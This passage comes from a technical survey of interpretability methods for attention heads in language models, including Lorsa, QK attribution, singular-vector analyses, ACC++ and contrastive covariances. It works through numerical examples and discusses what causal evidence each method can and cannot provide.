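He and colleagues wanted one-dimensional queries and keys too, but performance dropped sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. They therefore kept the original number of dimensions and saved parameters by having groups of small heads share query and key matrices. Performance also fell when there were fewer groups than original heads.

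| Per layer | Pythia-160M, original | Pythia-160M, Lorsa | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Separate query and key matrices | 12 | 96 | 32 | 256 |
| Query and key dimensions | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Output dimensions per head | 64 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| Active heads per token | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Parameters | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

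A group of small heads is almost the same as one ordinary head with a sparsity rule on each output dimension, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They still count the small heads separately because heads in the same group often have different roles, and some groups have no common theme.

The small heads include narrower versions of known types, such as induction for surnames or for the token "you". Heads 5.0 and 5.7 of Pythia-160M contribute almost equally to the "you" head, even though head 5.0 contributes far more to induction overall. In Llama, some small heads attend from all later tokens in a passage to words about one topic, such as the presidency. The version published at ICLR 2026 adds induction heads that work on characters within tokens.

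To compare Lorsa with SAEs, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features per layer of Pythia-160M and predict their behaviour on new text. They scored the predictions for activations and source positions separately in each of the 12 layers, which gave 24 comparisons. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. This is good evidence that Lorsa heads are about as readable as SAE features, but these scores, like other automated scores, do not measure sensitivity.

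Lorsa shares some weaknesses of attention SAEs. Most of its heads were inactive in these experiments, although Wang and colleagues later developed an initialisation that greatly reduces the problem. Lorsa and SAEs also tended to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### How many original heads each unit uses

He and colleagues estimated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each small Lorsa head. They expressed the output of every original head as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs and averaged the coefficients over more than a million tokens. They then counted how many original heads it takes to account for over 90% of a Lorsa head.

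The paper's main text says that about 25% of the small heads are spread over several original heads, but the breakdown in its appendix gives about half. A quarter of the small heads draw on two original heads, an eighth on three, and an eighth on more than three, so the 25% figure matches the share that draws on three or more. The threshold for counting a small head as coming from a single original head is also strict, because one that gets 85% of its output from one original head and 15% from another counts as spread over two.

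### Arithmetic heads and "36+62="

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found a family of small heads that bring numbers to the position where the model has to answer a sum. They tested each head on all pairs in a 100 by 100 grid of numbers. For "36+62=", three heads in layer 16 respond to the first number. None of them identifies 36 alone, but together they rule out every other number:

| Head responds to | Numbers still possible |
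|---|---|
| Numbers from 27 to 43 | 27 to 43 |
| Numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6 | 34, 35, 36 |
| Numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |

Three heads in layer 15 do the same for the second number. One responds to numbers ending in 2, one to numbers from 55 to 99, and one to numbers from 38 to 63, so 62 is the only number all three respond to.

The heads' roles depend on the operation. The head for a second number ending in 2 responds in subtraction when the smaller number ends in 2, and in division when the second number is 2. The heads also follow their conditions less exactly on ordinary text, where the head for endings 6, 7 and 8 attends mostly to numbers ending in 7 and only sometimes to those ending in 6.

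The overlap shows that the model has enough information to identify 36, but not that later layers combine the three conditions in this way. One test would be to remove the heads one at a time. If later layers do combine the conditions, removing the head for endings 6, 7 and 8, for example, should make the model start to give the answers for 34 and 35. The example also differs from attention superposition as defined above, because it concerns one number described by several small heads, which could all come from the same original head.

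### Replacing attention and MLPs together

Lorsa replaces only attention, whereas the earlier *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders to trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that this method holds the attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain where the model attends. The replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the features are right because, as they also note, the method adds back whatever the transcoders miss.

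Jermyn and colleagues tried to fill the gap by adding attention output SAEs to such graphs. This helped less than they expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, introduced Complete Replacement Models in February 2026. These use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for attention, so every step in a graph passes through sparse units. In an earlier trial, He and colleagues reported clean circuits for an entire toy transformer. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Each Lorsa layer there has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*.

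A complete replacement is not always better than the original parts. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs directly from MLP neurons and measured how much of the model's computation the graphs accounted for. With 10 to 100 active units, Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. For attention, the equivalent baseline would be a graph built from the original heads.

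### Retraining the model for sparser attention

Instead of finding a simpler description of a trained model, researchers can change the model until its attention is simple. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, give every head a switch for each pair of positions, or edge. The switch is on with a probability that depends on the query and key:

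$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-q^T k}}$$

When a switch is off, nothing moves along that edge. Further training minimises the expected number of open edges while keeping the prediction loss below a chosen limit. It pushes harder for sparsity when the loss is under the limit and less hard when the loss is over it.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before training | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Limit on the loss afterwards | 3.50 | 2.29 |
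| Edges still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Training time on one H100 GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads that preserves 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On the task of continuing a repeated sequence of letters, the ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one 9. Across all their tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

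The gain extends to links between features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the prediction "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Computing all the links for a prompt took minutes instead of several hours.

The rise in loss is small, and a benchmark comparison found little change in OLMo's abilities. The short training texts are a more serious limitation, although a Llama model with one billion parameters also kept its accuracy on two retrieval tasks in a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens.

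The main drawback is that training produces a different model. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after training. For individual edges, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they want a model that people can understand, rather than an explanation of the original. But someone who needs to know why a deployed model gave a particular answer cannot rely on the circuits of its sparse version. Lorsa and MTCs suit that purpose better, despite their errors.

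In the toy model, functions share heads because there are too few heads. GPT-2 can evidently copy letters with 9 heads instead of 61 at almost the same overall loss, so a shortage of heads does not force it to spread the work so widely. Much of the spread may be redundancy that ordinary training does not penalize. Alternatively, each remaining head may now serve more functions, which cannot be detected by examining circuits for one task at a time.

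### Whether the dictionary creates the spread

A sparse dictionary could also make a computation look spread across several heads when it isn't. Like an SAE trained on a whole layer, MTCs and Lorsa can use one fewer active unit by merging two things that different heads usually do at the same time.

Lorsa's shared matrices may add to this effect. The roughly 6,000 small heads in a Pythia layer share only 96 attention patterns. If training produces a pattern between those of two original heads, all 64 small heads that share it can appear to come from both.

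Each Lorsa unit must write along one direction, which also affects the count. An operation that copies 20 directions through two heads counts as 20 units spread across heads, while a skip trigram in one head counts as a single unit. The estimates of 25% or 50% are therefore shares of Lorsa's units, and the share of the model's functions that are spread across heads may be very different.

In a control experiment that helps show how much the spread across heads matters, He and colleagues fixed Lorsa's query and key matrices to those of the original heads, so each small head had to use the attention pattern of exactly one original head. The share of variation that Lorsa failed to capture rose from 11.2% to 12.4%. This experiment is close to Anthropic's single-head test, but the effect looks much smaller. The two results may still be compatible, because a slight reduction in error at a fixed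 number of active units can be equivalent to adding many units.

The same experiment provides some evidence that the spread is not purely an artefact. Lorsa did about as well starting from random query and key matrices (11.3%) as from the original ones, so it does not need to inherit its attention patterns. If half of the units still match a single original head after a random start, the method does not spread every unit across several heads, and the units that remain spread deserve more attention. The same match would be weaker evidence after a start from the original matrices, because the units could have inherited it.

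A stricter control would apply these methods to a model known to have a separate head for each function, such as the toy model with its five true heads. Any spread in the MTC or Lorsa results would then come from the method, and researchers could subtract it from the estimates for real models.

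## Explaining where a head attends in terms of concepts

A dictionary of attention outputs describes what heads write but can't explain why they attend where they do, because a head's output $z$ already incorporates its attention weights. Kamath and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns traces this prediction back to the first "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads attended there. Researchers have to examine the QK circuit to explain that.

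### QK attribution

QK attribution, the method Kamath and colleagues use, splits a head's score for two positions into contributions from pairs of features. It uses SAEs trained on the residual stream. At the two positions, the SAE gives

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i(q)\, d_i + b + e_q \qquad x_k = \sum_j f_j(k)\, d_j + b + e_k$$

where $f_i(q)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at position $q$, $b$ is the decoder bias and $e$ is the reconstruction error. The score is $x_q^T M x_k$, with $M = W_Q^T W_K / \sqrt{d_{head}}$. Multiplying out the two sums gives

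$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} f_i(q) f_j(k)\, d_i^T M d_j + \sum_i f_i(q)\, d_i^T M b + \sum_j f_j(k)\, b^T M d_j + b^T M b + E$$

where $E$ collects the five products that contain an error. The terms add up exactly to the score. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions, so researchers sort them by size and read the descriptions of the largest.

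Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary Smith" and "Aunt Sally", and ends with "Aunt Mary". The features active at the final "Mary" are "current token is Mary", at strength 2, and "name of an aunt or uncle", at strength 1. The head's interaction strength $d_i^T M d_j$ is 0.5 between "current token is Mary" and "previous token was Mary", and 1 between "name of an aunt or uncle" and itself. The cross terms, bias terms and errors are all zero.

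| Key position | "Previous token was Mary" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" | Mary pair adds | Aunt pair adds | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Smith | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Sally | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |

"Sue" gets most of the attention because it matches in two ways. The zero cross terms show that the matches are independent. If the head compared only one direction in the query with one direction in the key, the product of the two cross terms at "Sue" would equal $3 \times 2 = 6$.

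Kamath and colleagues found that the same two kinds of pair contributed to the score in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a prompt about an Aunt Mary Sue, and that the cross terms were weak. The query-side bias also interacted with general name features in the key, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query contains. An earlier step of induction depended on content too. The heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt" mainly match "first name" features in the query with "title preceding name" features in the key.

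### What the scores leave out

A head's attention depends on how the scores compare across positions, but QK attribution explains one score at a time. If the query-side bias adds 4 to all three scores in the example, it is the largest single term at "Sue" but has no effect on the attention weights, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) deals with this by using relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. For "Sue" it is $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$. The Mary pair contributes 1.5 of this, the aunt pair contributes 1, and a constant bias cancels out. Relative attention only approximates the softmax, in which one strong competitor matters more than several weak ones.

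Luger and colleagues point out that, because positions compete for attention, a head can also attend to A if it is present and otherwise to B by giving A higher scores. The score for B alone would not show this rule. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

Explanations in terms of concept pairs can also miss the effect of position. Many models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The interaction between two features is then $d_i^T W_Q^T R_\tau W_K d_j$, up to the usual scaling, where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for a distance of $\tau$ tokens. If the query and key parts are both $(1, 0)$, their dot product is 1 without rotation, 0 after a quarter turn and −1 after a half turn. The same pair of concepts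 can therefore raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of induction, although it probably matters when a text names several aunts.

The error terms are exact but have no description. If feature pairs contribute 2 to a score of 5 and errors contribute the other 3, most of the score is unexplained. The dictionary's other faults also affect the explanation. For example, an SAE that splits aunts' names into ten features can turn one interaction into a hundred small ones.

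The interaction strengths come from the weights, so researchers can also compute them without any text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calculates the score between every pair of features in a head and applies a softmax across the key features. It then looks for query features that would give most of their attention to a few key features, and for key features that would receive a lot of attention. This covers the whole dictionary at once, but applying the softmax across all key features is artificial. In a real text, the head applies it across positions, each with many active features, and most of the dictionary's features don't appear.

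### Fuzzy induction

In literal induction, the largest interaction is between "current token is X" in the query and "token after X" in the key. Luger and colleagues used QK attribution to show that some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku work the same way with more abstract features.

One of these heads matches rhymes. In a text where one line ends with "dream" and a later one with "gleam", the head attends from the second token of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". The word "gleam" has not appeared before, so the head matches its sound instead of a repeated token. The largest interaction is between a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound.

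The OV circuit works as it does in literal induction, so only the matching is fuzzy. The main feature it reads is "current token is a newline", and the main feature it writes makes a newline more likely. The same head also performs literal induction, attending from the end of "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm".

Other heads match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Literal copying is more common in early layers and fuzzy matching in middle ones. The induction score described earlier misses fuzzy induction because it compares only tokens. The rhyme explanation is based on attributions for one pair of positions. A stricter test would replace "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme and check whether attention to the newline falls.

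### Same-set suppression

The second case is a middle-layer head that attends mostly between places, people and teams. Its attention patterns were confusing. In a text about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. Luger and colleagues then wrote sentences in which one item did not belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

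The pattern was tested on 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", where one of the five cities was foreign. In 98% of them, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own.

The geometry of the queries and keys explains where the head attends. The researchers collected the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, the mean similarity between countries and their own cities was +0.17, so the query and key matrices reverse the sign.

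The foreign city hardly interacts with the country, and it attracts attention because the competing cities have low scores. If four cities score −3 each and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 83% of the attention among the five. An attribution for the foreign city alone would explain little of this attention.

The results were less clear-cut on ordinary text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so Luger and colleagues looked for the source of that feature. They found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and writes Zambian features at the position of "a". The later head reads these features as part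 of its key, which is called K-composition.

When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and when they used "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. This fits same-set suppression, since a place from the same set does not attend. But the median attention with the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so much of the original attention must depend on something more specific to Ivory Coast. Many other examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

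### Learning query and key features together

QK attribution takes its features from a dictionary that describes the whole residual stream, most of which may be irrelevant to a given head. Bilinear dictionary learning instead trains features specifically to reproduce attention:

1. Train two dictionaries at once on the residual stream before a layer. One produces the layer's queries and the other its keys. The main training signal is how well the resulting attention patterns match the real ones.
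2. Multiply the decoder directions of the two dictionaries to get a table $T^h_{ij}$, which gives the score that query feature $i$ and key feature $j$ add in head $h$.
3. Train a mask $m^h_{ij}$ over the table, with a penalty that pushes entries towards zero. The score becomes $\sum_{i,j} f_i(q)\, m^h_{ij} T^h_{ij}\, g_j(k)$, where $f$ and $g$ are the activations in the two dictionaries.

An SAE trained on attention patterns does not have to preserve score differences that barely affect attention. If one position scores 10, for example, another gets practically no attention whether it scores −10 or −20. An SAE trained to reconstruct the queries and keys themselves would still have to preserve that difference.

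In layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, dictionaries of 2,400 features reproduced the patterns well with 14 to 20 active features per dictionary. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the 69 million entries in the table, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000. Some of the remaining pairs were plausible, such as months attending to numbers that might be the day.

The small number of pairs is encouraging, but 80–95% of the features died in training, so the number may be small either because attention needs few concepts or because the training went badly. The table also grows with the product of the dictionary sizes, so two dictionaries of 24,576 features would need more than 7 billion entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

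### SAEs on queries and keys

A more direct approach is to train ordinary SAEs on the query and key vectors of a single head. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* does this for previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 Small and a two-layer model without MLPs. The induction heads had query features of the form "I am X" and key features of the form "I follow X", as the standard account of induction predicts. X was either one token or a group of related tokens.

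The two-layer model completes "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D" with "urs". The table gives the probability of "urs" when SAE reconstructions replace the induction head's queries and keys.

| Key features kept | Probability of "urs" |
|---|---|
| All | 0.88 |
| All except "I follow D" | 0.008 |
| Only "I follow D" | 0.78 |

The original model gave "urs" a probability of 0.89. About 90 key features are active at a typical token, but one of them accounts for nearly all of the effect, so a high L0 in a key dictionary does not mean that many concepts determine where the head attends.

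In the two-layer model's previous-token head, nearly every feature represented one position in the text. For example, the query feature for position 40 had its largest dot product with the key feature for position 39. The results were weaker in GPT-2 Small. Features of its previous-token head were spread over 10 to 20 positions. In the "Dursley" example, the reconstruction reduced an induction head's attention to "urs" from 0.63 to 0.13.

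Using separate SAEs for queries and keys leaves open which query features go with which key features. *S³-Attention* (2026), a method for handling long texts, trains one TopK SAE on keys and reuses it for queries, so the same feature can appear in both. This makes matches easy to look up, which suits heads that attend to them. But a list of shared features would not explain the same-set suppression head, which lowers the scores of matches and attends to what is left.

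### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

Researchers can also look for the directions in the head's own weights, without training a dictionary. The singular value decomposition of the QK matrix is

$$W_Q^T W_K = \sum_r \sigma_r u_r v_r^T$$

where the $u_r$ are perpendicular query-side directions, the $v_r$ are perpendicular key-side directions and the $\sigma_r$ are their strengths. Before scaling, the score is then a sum with one term per direction pair:

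$$x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k = \sum_r (x_q^T u_r)\, \sigma_r\, (v_r^T x_k)$$

For a head in GPT-2 Small, the sum has at most 64 terms and no cross terms. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that only a few of the terms usually matter. They used the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

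The largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less is treated as noise, and the remaining terms as signal. If the terms are 5, 1, 0.5, −0.4 and −1.2, the last four add up to −0.1, so only the first is signal. The 256 IOI prompts typically had 20 or fewer signal terms, and often just two or three. The signal terms varied with the prompt, so the weights alone would not have identified them.

This rule favours short lists, because positive and negative terms cancel. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) used a better control, randomly rotating the singular vectors of heads in Pythia-160M while keeping the singular values the same. The sparsity disappeared. The terms that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values. The sparsity therefore comes from the particular directions, not from a few large singular values.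 For most of the IOI heads they studied in Pythia, one to four singular vectors were enough to reconstruct the relative attention.

### When singular vectors should match features

A sparse sum does not prove that each singular vector stands for a concept, so Franco and colleagues studied a toy model in which they could see the features directly. They added an attention head to the toy network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained the head to attend when one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. The head developed one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors aligned with the two features.

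They also proved what happens for a single feature pair. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features that can appear in the query, and let $x_1$ be the one that matters. After training, the query-side singular vector is proportional to

$$(XX^T)^{-1} x_1$$

and the same formula holds for the key. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^T$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector equals $x_1$ apart from its length. Otherwise it leans away from the other features. Suppose $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and the only other feature is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $x_1$ and is exactly perpendicular to the other feature. The head has learned the direction that best ignores the distraction, which differs from the direction of the concept.

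With several feature pairs, the features must also be nearly perpendicular to one another for the singular vectors to match them, because singular vectors are themselves perpendicular. In the toy model, the features became nearly perpendicular during training. This may be harder to achieve in a real model, where many heads use the same features and place different requirements on them.

Singular vectors are therefore most likely to match a head's feature pairs when the head uses fewer pairs than it has dimensions, the features barely overlap, and the pairs differ in importance. If two pairs are equally important, their singular values are equal, and rotating the two singular vectors by any angle within their plane gives an equally valid decomposition. If a head uses more pairs than it has dimensions, some pairs have to share singular vectors. This is likely in an induction head that matches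 thousands of tokens in 64 dimensions.

Features and singular vectors may stay aligned under moderate departures from these conditions. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features as uneven as the SAE directions of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. Alignment also survived when they added RoPE. When the head had more features of interest than dimensions, most singular vectors still matched a feature, but the least important features shared singular vectors.

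### Attention-causal communication

Singular vectors can also help identify which earlier components caused a head to attend where it did. In 2025, Franco and Crovella called this the attention-causal communication (ACC) problem. The aim is to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended there if those components had not written to that subspace.

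Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improve on the original solution with a method called ACC++:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends strongly.
2. Write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of the outputs of the token embedding and all earlier heads and MLPs.
3. Project each output onto each query-side singular vector. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
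4. Estimate how much each candidate affects the attention weight after the softmax. Remove the most important one, recalculate the weight, and repeat until it falls below a threshold.

The same procedure finds signals on the key side. Applying it again to the heads that sent the signals produces a graph for the whole prompt from a single run of the model. ACC++ builds biases and RoPE into the token vectors, so each head still has one QK matrix.

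The original method chose components and directions separately and worked with scores before the softmax. The new one gives much smaller graphs on the IOI task:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

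Most signals used a single singular direction. A signal counted as interpretable if a language model judged that the signal's description fitted the contexts where the signal was strongest significantly more often than it fitted random contexts. This test only rules out descriptions that fit no better than chance, so the falling percentages are a reason for concern about larger models.

The graphs also varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the order of the two names determined which signals the heads received. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the same components were involved but often exchanged different signals, which a list of heads would not show.

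Removing signals in step 4 tests whether one head's attention depends on them, with everything else fixed. Greedy removal may not find the smallest set, and a signal that a head's attention depends on may still have little effect on the model's answer.

### Contrastive covariances

If researchers already have a concept in mind, they can look for the part of the query and key spaces that carries it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this without an SAE:

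1. For each query vector, which they also call $q$, collect a key $k^+$ that matches it on the concept and a key $k^-$ that does not. Keep everything else about the two keys the same.
2. Average the products over many examples and subtract: $\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^+)^T] - \mathbb{E}[q\,(k^-)^T]$.
3. Take the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. The number of singular values needed to capture 99% of the sum of their squares gives the number of dimensions, and the singular vectors give the directions in the query and key spaces.

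Suppose queries and keys have two entries, each 1 or −1, and the concept is the first entry. The product of the query's and key's first entries is always 1 for matching keys and always −1 for the others, a difference of 2. The second entries have the same average product in both cases, so their contributions cancel. $\Delta C$ then has a single nonzero entry, which correctly picks out the first dimension.

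In toy heads, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all the variables. When the head lacked room, it stored the variables in superposition, and the method failed to separate them.

Lee and colleagues then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that attend to the items of a requested category in a list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each needed only one dimension. Swapping two keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention from one item to the other, such as from a fruit to an animal, far more than swapping their components in a random five-dimensional subspace. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use something outside this subspace.

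One study found two separate mechanisms for answering questions such as "Which box is the jam in?". One uses the order of the items and takes up two or three dimensions. The other uses the item's identity and takes up nine or ten. Changing both moved most of the attention to another box, while changing either alone moved less.

The method also splits each score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, which shows how much of the score the other two parts leave unexplained. In one example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the identity part another, but neither mistake was visible in the head's final attention. The main limitation is that researchers must choose the concepts, and the model may divide the space differently.

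### Splitting the query and key weights

Two methods from 2026 split the weight matrices into simple parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) writes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ as sums of parts that each read one direction of the residual stream. The parts are trained so that only a few are needed on any input, and so that the model still works when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded parts to remove. Each part can span all the heads in a layer.

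In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts in one attention layer, so at most 720 pairs can interact in each head. In one pair, the query part matters on verbs such as "is" and "seems" after "it" or "there", and the key part responds to "it". Another pair directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

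The analysis includes RoPE, so it shows how the effect of each pair of concepts changes with distance. One pair directs attention to punctuation and line breaks in several heads, but it acts over a few tokens in some and over many in another.

The approach may not scale well. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same part of the matrix, and asked it to pick the odd one out. With this approach's parts, it was right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With parts from their own method, which ties each part to a feature of the model's activations, it was right 57% of the time. The gap is large, although they were comparing a competing method with their own.

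Cao and colleagues also split all the weight matrices of GPT-2 Small and looked at heads known from the IOI task. Head 8.6 helps the model avoid the repeated name, "John" in the example above. Its keys use information from a head that detects repeated names and from an induction head. Deleting one query part and one key part from its weights removed much of its usual attention pattern. In the induction head, 5.5, they found a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow names, and deleting both parts suppressed induction. But this key part responds after any name, so it cannot explain how the head finds the token that followed "John" in particular.

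## Causal evidence that concepts drive particular behaviours

A concept can affect where a head attends without affecting the model's answer, because other heads may supply the same information or later layers may not use it. To show that a concept drives a behaviour, researchers have to intervene on its direction and see whether the behaviour changes.

### Grades of evidence

Five kinds of evidence can link a feature to a behaviour:

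| Evidence | What researchers do | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Compare the feature's activations with and without the behaviour | The feature marks the behaviour | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Attribution | Estimate the feature's effect from weights or gradients | A shortlist of features to test | Whether the estimate holds for a large change |
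| Ablation | Remove the feature and run the model again | The behaviour depends on the feature in these texts | Whether the feature's label is right |
| Steering | Add or scale the feature's direction | The feature can change the behaviour in this context | Whether it normally does so |
| Prediction without the dictionary | Use the label to predict the result of an experiment that does not involve the SAE | The label describes the model and not just the SAE | Whether the exact direction is one of the model's own parts |

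Even with unlimited text, a feature's co-occurrence with a behaviour is weak evidence that it drives that behaviour. Suppose activations have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero on every ordinary text. The rules $F = x_1$ and $F = x_1 + 5x_2$ give the same output on all such text, but adding the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ raises the output by 0.6 under the first rule and by 4.6 under the second. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that a co-occurrence method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but the wider pattern is similar.

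Attribution uses the slope of the output with respect to the feature. If $m$ is a measure of the behaviour, changing a feature's activation from $f$ to $f'$ has an estimated effect of

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}(f' - f)$$

and one backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all features at once. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect correctly in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect. Predictions from a linear probe were right in only 17–35%. The probe read only the last token and predicted no change for features inactive there, which may be why it did worse than a coin toss.

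The slope can still give a wrong estimate when the response levels off. Suppose $m$ equals the feature's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At an activation of 3, the slope is zero, so the attribution estimate is zero, but removing the feature lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. Averaging the slopes at activations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7, then multiplying by the change in activation, −3, gives −1.2, which is much closer to the true effect of −1.

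Ablation avoids this approximation, but if researchers delete a feature and also replace the activation with its SAE reconstruction, the result mixes the effect of the deletion with that of the reconstruction error. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares the edited reconstruction with an unedited one. Researchers can also add the SAE's error back after the edit.

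Ablation can also understate a feature's role. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that a model may attend to the same information at several tokens, so a behaviour removed at one position can be rebuilt from another. Steering is less affected by this redundancy because it adds a signal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the two methods as complementary, in that ablation suggests a feature is necessary on a set of texts and steering suggests it is sufficient in a context.

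Successful steering does not prove that a feature's label is right. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of a feature labelled as reasoning that actually responds to words such as "wait". Steering with it makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then reconsider its answer because it usually does so after that word.

A head's role should also carry over to other prompts. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this for attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads damaged calculations with clock times far more than other tasks. Restoring the most important head's usual output on the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This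 raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying the output from a control prompt that also used subtraction raised it by 1.34. The head evidently carried general context rather than a separable instruction to add.

None of the heads tested this way transferred an operation cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and it applied only to whole heads, so individual features might still transfer an operation.

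### Names before and after "and"

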